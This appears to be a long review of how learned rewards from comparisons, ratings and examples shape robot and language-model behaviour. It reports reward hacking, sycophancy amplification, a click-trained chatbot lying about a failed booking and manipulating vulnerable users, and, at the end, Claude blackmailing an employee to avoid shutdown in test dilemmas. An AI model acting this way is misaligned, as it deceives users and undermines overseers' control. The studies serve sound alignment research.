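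EPIC requires the true reward, which engineers normally don't have. But they can train a classifier to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the original recordings and use it to estimate the KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Hiding the food raised this measure from 4.7 to 45.7. It is an imperfect warning sign, since noisy answers slightly reduced it in one version of Reacher.

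The researchers tried using a fixed classifier to penalise the policy for leaving the training data, but the agent exploited the classifier's errors too, and performance got worse. They also tried 50 rounds of adding comparisons with the latest policy's attempts and updating the reward model, but the policy remained poor. That test was preliminary, and its result does not fit well with the Pong result. Asking for comparisons throughout training can prevent some failures, but it does not guarantee a good policy.

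### Sorting attempts into a ranking

Engineers who can't collect new behaviour can still choose better questions about the recordings they have. Chen and colleagues, who devised the rippling-water example, built six small grid tasks in which all the comparisons are made before policy training. Three use the water. In the other three, the goal is usually in one position, the correct door is usually in the upper wall, or the key is usually yellow. These coincidences hold in 90% of training environments but not in testing.

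In one of the water tasks, obstacles appear at random and can block the agent far from the goal. The water then calms even though the agent has failed, so a judge can reject calm water as the aim.

IMPEC picks the recording whose rank would give the most information about the reward model's weights. The person places it in an ordered list by comparing it with recordings already there. Its position then implies how it compares with every other recording in the list. Twenty recordings without ties form 190 pairs, but sorting the recordings takes at most 69 answers.

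Average returns rose from 8.7 to 17.7 in the lava task and from 3.5 to 7.2 when the goal moved in testing, but hardly changed in the key and door tasks. Returns rose mainly because fewer runs learned the wrong goal. The statistical evidence is weak because each method had only five runs. One wrong answer can also cause an attempt to be ranked wrongly against many others, and the tests used little noise. Ranking cannot help if calm water never appears away from the goal.

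### Asking why one attempt is better

A person comparing two behaviours can also give the reason for their choice. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that should handle the larger of two cubes. Suppose a reward model gives s points for the larger cube and c points for the red one. If the larger cube is always red, it scores s + c more than the other cube, and any split of that total between size and colour fits the comparisons. After the colours are swapped, the difference is s − c, so the model picks the wrong cube if c exceeds s.

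This happened with camera images. A reward model for picking up cubes got 83% of comparisons right with familiar colours but only 17% after the swap. Training a single model on four tasks, two with a larger red cube and two with a larger blue one, raised accuracy after the swap to 53%. Adding the reason "the cube is larger" raised it to 96%. The method turns the reason into a direction in the model's representation of an attempt and trains the model so that differences along that direction account for the preference. In the example, this pushes c towards 0.

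In a version without images, giving reasons for just a quarter of the comparisons improved performance from 54% to 78%. But a program generated both the preferences and the reasons, and real people may give incomplete or wrong reasons.

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name several qualities, such as speed and care, and compare attempts on each. In one simulated task, the goal was to put a nut quickly onto the right-hand peg, but the recordings showed it going either quickly onto the left-hand peg or slowly onto the right-hand one. Comparing speed and choice of peg separately lets the policy aim for high scores on both, whereas a single overall preference mixes them. Across four real and two simulated tasks, this approach beat methods that used success labels or overall comparisons by 38 percentage points.

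### Large pretrained reward models

Pretraining on images, text and robot recordings might make such shortcuts rarer. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on more than a million recordings, using comparisons constructed by a program. Some pairs contrast a good attempt with a failure, others the right task with a different one, and others a recording with a partly rewound version of itself. All the videos have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality. On a real robot, training with Robometer's rewards raised a pretrained policy's success at one task from 20% to 85%. With a rival reward model, RoboReward, the policy reached only 55%, because RoboReward often gave full marks for unrelated behaviour such as picking up the wrong object.

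Robometer has the same weakness in other settings. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) used it to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points, with no clear change in wrong-drawer failures. The effect carried over to a real arm, where Robometer training raised wrong-drawer failures from 8% to 24% of trials.

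The reward model had looked accurate because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts that achieved little, and these were easy to recognise. When successes were compared only with failures involving the wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the increase with a formula for training that limits how far a policy moves from its starting behaviour:

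new share ∝ old share × exp(score / c)

A smaller c allows larger changes. The table applies the formula with c = 0.5, assuming for simplicity that every attempt gets the average score for its type.

| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Calculated share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17% | 0.64 | 30% |
| Upper drawer opened instead | 14% | 0.61 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% |

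In measurements after training, 27% of attempts succeeded and 25% failed by opening the wrong drawer. To become more common, opening the wrong drawer only has to score higher than the attempts it replaces, not higher than success.

Engineers can therefore check a reward before training by labelling the starting policy's attempts and comparing the average scores. This comparison predicted the outcome in all nine main tests, and seven of those predictions were made in advance. In one arrangement of a cube-stacking task, it predicted that training would make the robot stack the wrong cube more often, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%.

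One repair, tested in simulation, needs no labels. After each attempt, a program puts every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, re-renders the images and scores the new ones. In the drawer task, this lowered the average score for opening the wrong drawer from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average of 0.27 for all attempts. Training then no longer made this failure noticeably more common.

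These results don't show that comparisons in particular caused the failure. The main experiment used Robometer's estimate of success, which comes from a part of the model trained on success labels. RoboReward, which learned from progress scores, produced the same failure. Pretraining alone doesn't ensure a usable reward either. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained on scores from an unadapted vision-language model collected increasing predicted reward but never completed the task. *CLIFT* (2026) uses human comparisons to correct such a model for a humanoid robot, because uncorrected scores favour superficial progress and miss errors in execution.

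### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, by making preferred actions more probable relative to rejected ones. Suppose two actions each start with a probability of 10%, and training lowers the preferred one to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. The preferred action is now five times as probable as the rejected one, but the probability of taking some other action, which nobody has judged, has risen from 80% to 94%.

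Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *FlowPRO* that this can make robots move in implausible ways, far from both of the actions being compared. They add a penalty for moving either action's probability too far from its starting value, and train the policy to imitate the preferred action. Their method had the highest success rate of those they compared on four tasks with real two-armed robots.

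An operator creates each pair by rewinding the robot to just before an error and demonstrating a better continuation. Both options start in the same scene, so the background can't explain the preference. But the preferred movement always comes from a person and the rejected one from the robot, so the operator's habits, such as pausing before a grasp, could also become a cue for which movement is preferred.

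### Copying a cue and seeking it

A cloned policy and a policy trained on a learned reward can pick up the same coincidence and fail in different ways. Suppose that, in recordings of an arm reaching for a target, the better attempts are also slightly faster. Behavioural cloning would copy the recorded speeds, and the arm would at worst move a little too fast. A reward model might instead learn

reward = −distance + 0.02 × speed

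If the recorded distances run from 0 to 1 and the speeds from 0 to 5, speed adds at most 0.1 and rarely decides a comparison. But an arm that spins at a speed of 100 earns 2 points, more than it could lose by missing the target, and reinforcement learning searches for this kind of high-scoring behaviour.

A policy that learns a cue by imitation fails when the situation changes, for example when the dashboard light no longer comes on at the right moment. If the cue is rewarded instead, the policy can fail even in the original situation, because it learns to produce the cue itself by calming the water, spinning the arm or blocking the camera.

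This applies only to cues the robot can influence. If a reward model adds two points whenever the wall is blue, every action in a blue room gets those points, so the robot's choices stay the same. But a cloned policy that uses the wall to choose its action will fail when someone repaints the room.

Cue-seeking can also show up before the robot is deployed, for example as predicted rewards far above those of the best recordings. The drawer experiment gave less warning because success was also rising, and only a separate count of wrong-drawer failures revealed the problem.

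## Collecting comparisons and ratings for language models

Training can change every word of a language model's answers, so the model can learn to produce any cue in the text that raises its reward, such as length, a confident tone or flattery. These cues affect the reward through the judgements of people, or of another language model used in their place because it is cheaper. Developers collect these judgements as comparisons or as ratings, which range from a seven-point scale to a thumbs-up.

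### The same answers, rated and compared

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and comparisons of the same answers from the small language model Alpaca-7B. For 500 pairs of answers, one group of people rated each answer separately from 1 to 7. Another group saw the two answers side by side and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons, counting the higher-rated answer as the winner and equal ratings as a tie. The language model GPT-3.5-Turbo judged about 42,000 pairs in the same two ways.

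The two formats disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs judged by people and 58% of those judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures.) But most of the disagreements involved a tie.

| | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings often produce ties. Someone who finds one answer slightly better may still give both a 5, which counts as a disagreement between the two formats if they choose the better answer in a direct comparison. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same answer in 66% of cases.

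Some of the disagreement also comes from using different people for each format. Bansal and colleagues measured how well one person's comparisons matched the majority verdict of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the ratings against the comparisons in the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2, or 63.1%. The two formats agreed about as well as one person did with the majority of a group using the same format. A majority verdict should be steadier than one person's, so the format may still have had some effect, but the 59.4% figure greatly exaggerates it.

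It is also unclear whether people look for different things when they rate answers than when they compare them. Bansal and colleagues write in their abstract that people gave denser answers higher ratings but preferred accuracy in comparisons. But in an example they discuss in detail, the people comparing chose the denser answer, and the people rating marked it down for its density.

### Judging a model in the format that trained it

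Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. They had too few human judgements to train on, so they used judgements from GPT-3.5-Turbo. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model, using both ratings and comparisons. The table shows how much each reward model raised the win rate above that of a randomly chosen Alpaca-7B answer.

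| Reward model trained on | Judged by comparisons | Judged by ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +11.2 points | +4.3 points |
| Ratings | +5.3 points | +5.0 points |

Training on comparisons looks twice as good as training on ratings when people evaluate the answers by comparing them, but no better when they rate them. The 0.7-point lead for ratings in the right-hand column is too small to show that each evaluation format favours the reward model trained on that format.

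Ties can explain only part of the pattern. A tie counts as half a win for each side, so a format that produces many ties makes all differences look smaller. That should have shrunk both gains in the right-hand column, but only one shrank much. Some qualities that win comparisons seem not to earn higher ratings. Developers who train and test with comparisons alone could therefore overestimate how much their model has improved.

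### Distracting the judge

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant features influence one format more than the other. They used four language models from the Llama and Qwen families as judges. Each judge first chose between two existing answers. Another model then rewrote the losing answer, without changing its content, to make it more assertive, wordier and more complex, or more flattering, and the judge chose again.

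The rewriting reversed about 35% of the judges' choices when they compared the answers directly, but only 9% when they scored each answer from 1 to 7. The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect. These reversals aren't necessarily errors, because nobody had verified which answer was better. The "flattering" version was mainly polite and encouraging, so the test doesn't show how judges treat an answer that agrees with a user's mistake.

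A low reversal rate can also mean that the scores hardly respond to anything. A judge that gave every answer a 6 would have no reversals, but its scores would be useless. In a second test, both answers followed all of a prompt's formatting instructions, such as writing three paragraphs and including certain keywords. The judges gave the two answers identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. The identical scores were correct because following the instructions was the only criterion, but a scale too coarse to detect real differences would also have produced them.

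Tripathi and colleagues therefore also varied the quality of the answers. One answer followed all three instructions, while the other broke one, two or three of them and sounded more assertive. Two large judge models that scored the answers separately identified the better one about as often as when the worse one did not sound assertive. When they compared the answers directly, the assertive tone sharply reduced their accuracy, especially if the worse answer broke only one or two instructions. The scores did respond to quality in this test, but a broken formatting rule is a clear fault that a program can check, and many differences between real answers are subtler.

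In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) measured how often judges agreed with people on two sets of answer pairs. In one set, the worse answer looked good but failed to follow the instruction. The other set contained ordinary answers from various language models.

| Judge | Misleading answers: scores | Misleading answers: comparisons | Ordinary answers: scores | Ordinary answers: comparisons |
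|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Scores were more accurate than comparisons for misleading answers but less accurate for ordinary ones. Putting two answers side by side seems to magnify small differences, which helps when those differences matter and does harm when they are superficial. In 64 of 100 wrong verdicts, the judges' written explanations still correctly described the worse answer's weakness.

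Jeong and colleagues therefore had judges assess each answer separately in writing before comparing the two. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on misleading answers from 68% to 78% but lowered it on ordinary ones from 67% to 64%.

Neither study trained a policy on these judgements. Reinforcement learning favours answers that appeal to the judge, whether or not they are good, so a judge will probably see more misleading answers as training goes on. This is a reason to be cautious about relying only on direct comparisons by a language model. It is less clear whether the same applies to human judges, because the best evidence on people here is the 500 pairs in Bansal and colleagues' study.

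### What preference data rewards

The choice of answers to compare also limits what a reward model can learn. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those people express in it. For example, if both answers in every pair refuse a request, the data can't show whether people want refusals.

Two of the seven datasets examined, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave participants the same instruction for starting conversations. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model prompted to give answers with diverse values, and they differed more in content. The same person's choices could therefore teach a reward model about tone in PRISM and about values in Community Alignment.

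To find out which features people rewarded, the researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. A small network represented each difference using about four of 32 features, and a language model named the features. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of being chosen |
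|---|---|---|
| LMArena | headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Reddit | offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 points |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

Developers often mix such datasets, although they can contradict each other. Visitors to LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, often preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, while the people who judged answers for HH-RLHF preferred the refusal.

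The result for sustainability shows how reasonable choices can produce a spurious cue. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability. People were rejecting answers that strayed from the question. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the Community Alignment participants described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalise sustainability even when someone asks about it. Similarly, a dislike of evasive answers could teach a model never to admit uncertainty.

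These are correlations, so a feature may only accompany what people cared about. For refusals, however, the researchers also reversed the labels on 1,000 LMArena pairs in which an unsafe answer had typically beaten a refusal, then retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. The original labels had therefore caused much of the problem.

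Another way to audit preference data is to check its labels against a separate reward model. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) did this for five public datasets. In four of them, the reward model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The paper combined this check with measures of prompt quality and task type to select a smaller mixture of data. Models trained on that mixture did better on standard benchmarks than models trained on any of the original datasets. But the check can't detect a bias that the labels and the reward model share. If both favour long answers, they will agree on the pairs that teach this preference, and filtering will keep those pairs.

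### How a slight preference grows

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, traced several cues from the training data into reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs of answers, people had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none.

The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models trained on the same data collection scored them. On average across the five features, people slightly disliked answers with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while the reward models tended to score those answers higher (+0.36).

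The reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of people in more than half the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but in only about 15% for lists, which people also liked. For flattery, people chose the version with exaggerated flattery about 50% of the time, and the reward models favoured it about as often. Language models prompted to act as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time.

To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. The rate at which the reward models disagreed with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon. It rose by about 4 or 5 points for lists and flattery, because the original reward models had not favoured these features more than people did. Developers therefore need to measure whether a reward model favours a feature too much before they train against it.

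Even a reward model that reproduces people's preferences exactly can produce a much more extreme policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where they define sycophancy as agreement with a user's false belief. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 30% of its answers and corrects the user in the rest. When people compare the two kinds of answer, they pick the agreeing one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, agreement then scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, more than correction.

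Training changes the shares of the two kinds of answer according to the formula from the drawer experiment, where a smaller c lets the policy move further from its starting behaviour.

| Strength of training | Share of answers that agree with the user |
|---|---|
| Before training | 30% |
| c = 1 | 39% |
| c = 0.2 | 76% |
| c = 0.1 | 96% |

A 60–40 preference has turned into almost constant agreement, even though the reward model is accurate about what people prefer. More comparisons from the same people would only make the 0.41-point estimate more precise.

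The example gives every answer of the same kind the same score. Real scores vary, and Shapira and colleagues prove that the average gap then determines the direction of change only when training is gentle. With strong training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even if agreeing answers score lower on average. The result also depends on the starting policy. If the model had agreed in only 0.1% of its answers before training, it would still agree in less than 1% of them at c = 0.2.

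Such gaps in reward were common in their experiments, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they tested. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level.

### Length, hedging and flattery in newer reward models

Developers have known about the bias towards long answers for years, and some have overcorrected for it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a short correct answer (about 171 words on average), a padded correct answer (about 477) and a wrong answer (about 184). A reward model without a length bias should rank the short and padded correct answers above the wrong one equally often.

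An older reward model did little better than chance at ranking short correct answers above wrong ones, but usually ranked the correct answers higher when they were padded, so its apparent success came from length. Several newer models, whose developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers, were more likely to rank a wrong answer above a correct one if the correct one was padded. Adding a length penalty to one of these newer models, on the assumption that it favours long answers, would make it worse.

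All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also scored confident wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. A language model trained on such rewards would learn to leave out expressions of uncertainty when users most need them.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. For length, they calculated the average difference between a reward model's internal representations of padded and short answers. They then removed the component along that difference from the model's representation of each new answer before it computed the score. This method reduced the biases related to length, hedging and the order of answers. It worked less well for flattery, which doesn't seem to correspond to a single direction in the representation.

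Length and flattery are also hard to separate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Beigi and colleagues in which a policy trained to exploit only one of the two biases in a reward model also came to exploit the other. It can also be hard to measure them separately. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that, among 1,200 answers from Google's Gemini models, longer answers tended to get higher sycophancy scores. The judges may have given higher scores for length itself, or the longer answers may have contained more flattery, since praise adds words. However, for prompts that invited praise of the user, the most sycophantic answers were short and effusive, so length can't fully explain the scores.

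Judges may reward sycophancy even when told not to. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma compared answers using Anthropic's written principles for Claude, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Because this reward model was a simple combination of named behaviours, the researchers could see the problem and require the weight to be zero or negative. The same preference would be harder to find in a larger reward model.

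### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed this to a focus on short-term feedback.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that several reward signals score each answer during training and that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

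A calculation with invented numbers shows how both could contribute. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest correction 1 point more than a flattering answer, while users' clicks give the flattering answer 2 points more. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the clicks have 20%, the correction leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though the scores from each signal are unchanged.

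OpenAI's account doesn't isolate the effect of the clicks. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company calls its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish a comparison with a version trained without the new signal or say how heavily it weighted each signal.

The episode also doesn't show that ratings lead to more sycophancy than comparisons. A thumbs-up applies to one answer instead of a pair, but the people giving the feedback differ too. A thumbs-up comes from the person who asked the question, who may be pleased to hear that they are right, while a paid rater has less at stake. Also, only some users leave ratings. Either of these differences could matter more than the format.

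OpenAI's tests before the release didn't prevent the problem. The company had given the new model to a small number of users and measured their clicks, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used the model. The results were good, but if flattery earns approval in training, it will probably earn approval from test users too, just as the dashboard light still accompanied braking in new recordings. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because users liked it.

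### Training on simulated clicks

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already studied what happens when such clicks are the main training signal. Language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained a small chatbot to make approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely, then repeated the process with new conversations. The chatbot had undergone safety training and behaved almost entirely well at the start.

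In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking system returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. As with the robot hand's fake grasp, those giving feedback couldn't see what had happened.

In another setting, users discussed harmful urges as if with a therapist. When only 2% of them responded well to having their urges encouraged, the chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who looked only at average behaviour would hardly notice. The trained chatbots often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

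Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the chatbot's results on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using a language model to filter out problematic conversations worked better in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation.

The researchers set up the simulated users to reward harmful answers in these situations, so the experiments show what training can do with such feedback, but not how often real users give it. The experiments also didn't test comparisons, which might not have prevented the lie about the booking. A user who can't see the error would probably still prefer a false confirmation to an honest failure message.

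## Teaching language models with written examples and explanations

The chatbot that lied about a failed booking had learned from users' clicks. A developer could instead write the answer it should have given: "I'm sorry, the booking failed because of an error. You could try again tonight or call the airline." Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce this answer, so the developer doesn't have to wait for the model to produce an honest answer before rewarding it. But the example doesn't show which part of the answer matters, so it may not teach the model to tell a user that the next booking succeeded at twice the advertised price.

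| What the model learned from the example | What it does about the price |
|---|---|
| The tone | apologises for the wait and confirms the booking |
| The format | confirms the booking and lists two things the user could do next |
| The reason, that users need to know about problems | tells the user that the price has doubled |

All three models could reproduce the original example equally well. Training doesn't favour the one that learned the reason, because it minimises

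loss = −Σ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yⱼ is the j-th token (a word or part of a word) of the example answer, and p is the probability that the model gives this token after seeing the ones before it. The word "failed" is the point of the answer, but the formula gives it no more weight than "sorry".

### Cards and compass directions

Much of the evidence on how training on example answers generalizes comes from comparisons with reinforcement learning. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF and with best-of-N, which samples several answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. RLHF generalized better than supervised fine-tuning to inputs unlike the training data, but it produced less varied answers. The language models in that study are long out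 of date, and later debate has centred on a stronger claim, that models memorize their examples under supervised fine-tuning but learn the underlying rule under reinforcement learning.

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this on two tasks whose rules they could change. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values into an equation that equals 24. Under the rules given in the prompt, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed written directions through real streets. It had to name compass directions such as "northeast" in training, but turns such as "slightly left" in the test. Each task had a text version and a version with images.

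The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on examples, then trained it further with either more examples or reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, a program checked each answer, and the model could try again after seeing the program's response. The table shows performance under the new rules, measured as the share of games solved for the card game and the share of correct steps for navigation.

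| Task | Starting model | More examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Every training prompt stated the same rule, so a model could ignore it and still reproduce every example, just as a robot could ignore the instruction when the colour of the table identified the task. But a model that ignored the rule would also have earned full reward in reinforcement learning, so using a single rule can't by itself explain why the results differ.

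The starting model could already name relative turns, but further training on examples nearly eliminated this ability. Its accuracy fell to 1.3%, so low that it probably kept answering with compass directions. Reinforcement learning improved the ability, although the model still failed 85% of the card games under the new rule.

Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning worked better when the model could make more attempts with the checker's help. Reinforcement learning still needed the initial examples, which made the format of the model's answers stable enough for it to improve them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that developers can do without examples. It also doesn't show that human comparisons teach better than human examples, because the reward came from a program that had access to the right answer.

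### Whose answers the model trains on

People or another model usually write the example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it has just produced. A comparison of the two methods therefore varies both the kind of guidance and the source of the answers. Answers from outside the model can push it towards wording it would rarely choose and, like demonstrations given to a robot, often don't show it how to recover from its own mistakes.

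Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, tried to get the benefits of training on the model's own answers without collecting any new human judgements. They first fine-tuned a model on example answers and then used the change this produced as a reward:

reward = ln(p_after / p_before)

Here p_before and p_after are the probabilities of an answer before and after fine-tuning on the examples. An answer whose probability rose from 1% to 4% gets a reward of 1.4, and one whose probability fell from 2% to 1% gets −0.7. The model then wrote new answers and learned from these rewards through reinforcement learning.

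For the language model Mistral-7B, the average score on four benchmarks rose from 30.0 after ordinary fine-tuning to 32.4 after a second stage. The score for following instructions rose from 42.5 to 47.6 on one measure, while the score for school mathematics hardly changed (46.5 to 46.9). The human guidance was the same, so its format can't explain the gain. However, the second stage also used prompts from another dataset, which had no example answers but still exposed the model to a wider range of requests.

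Training on the model's own answers doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues also tested SPIN, an earlier method that treats each example as better than the model's own answer to the same prompt. SPIN averaged 28.3, lower than ordinary fine-tuning, possibly because the model's answer is sometimes better and SPIN then trains the model to avoid it.

### What the data contain

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), looks for the reason in the training data, and proposes filtering the examples to narrow the gap. It also cites evidence that small models trained on a stronger model's answers can reason better than those trained with reinforcement learning.

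Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that the information in the training answers and whether the model could already have produced them matter more than the name of the training method. Supervised fine-tuning, for example, can use answers from people, a stronger model, a long search, or the model itself after a program has checked them.

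Their argument uses the formula from the drawer experiment, in which training multiplies an answer's starting probability by exp(score/c). A rare answer becomes more common than a frequent one only if

score(rare) − score(frequent) > c × ln(p(frequent) / p(rare))

where p is the probability before training. If the frequent answer starts at 90% and the rare one at 1%, the rare one has to score 4.5 points more when c = 1, but only 0.9 points more when c = 0.2. Example answers fit the same formula if each answer's score is c × ln(p_examples / p_before), where p_examples is how often the answer occurs among the examples. This is close to the reward that Zhang and colleagues used.

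The formula doesn't work if the model would never produce the desired answer. Li and Liu therefore ask which behaviours are likely to appear in a realistic number of attempts. A behaviour that occurs 1% of the time has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts, and rewarding it when it appears can make it more common. A behaviour that occurs once in a billion attempts will almost certainly not appear, so there is nothing to reward. An example can show the model that behaviour directly, but supervised fine-tuning has no way of discovering a behaviour that is missing from the examples.

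Li and Liu ran no experiment, but Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested a central part of their argument in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They rewarded models for producing a film quotation about a box of chocolates. Qwen2-7B, which already produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. Models that the researchers had first trained on the quotation learned quickly, while models they had first trained to avoid it failed.

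These models earned a reward only for the complete quotation. When the researchers also rewarded partial matches, reinforcement learning could teach behaviour that the model had almost never produced. They tried the same idea on a competition mathematics problem, giving partial credit for useful steps. Partial rewards can therefore teach something new, but someone has to know what counts as progress, and both tests had a single known target.

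Clay and colleagues also gave models random rewards. If a model already tends to answer mathematics questions correctly, random rewards on a narrow set of such questions can strengthen this tendency and raise its score, even though the rewards contain no information about mathematics. Random rewards across a broad range of prompts made models worse. A better score after reinforcement learning therefore doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the feedback.

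Coverage also matters in theory. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove an upper limit on generalization error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training samples, so four times as much data halves the limit. The proof assumes a linear reward model and data that cover the relevant features well enough, so the guarantee does not extend to larger datasets that leave those features out.

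### The same refusal, with and without reasons

When Anthropic tried to stop its language model Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, it found a large difference between teaching an action and teaching the reasons for it. In one dilemma, Claude handles a company's email and discovers that an employee who is about to shut Claude down is having an affair. Claude sometimes blackmailed the employee. Other dilemmas tempted it to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

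Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that resembled these tests. Claude wrote the answers, and a language model removed any in which the assistant took the unethical option. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting answers with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well. The researchers believe the preference model was poor at identifying good behaviour in such situations.

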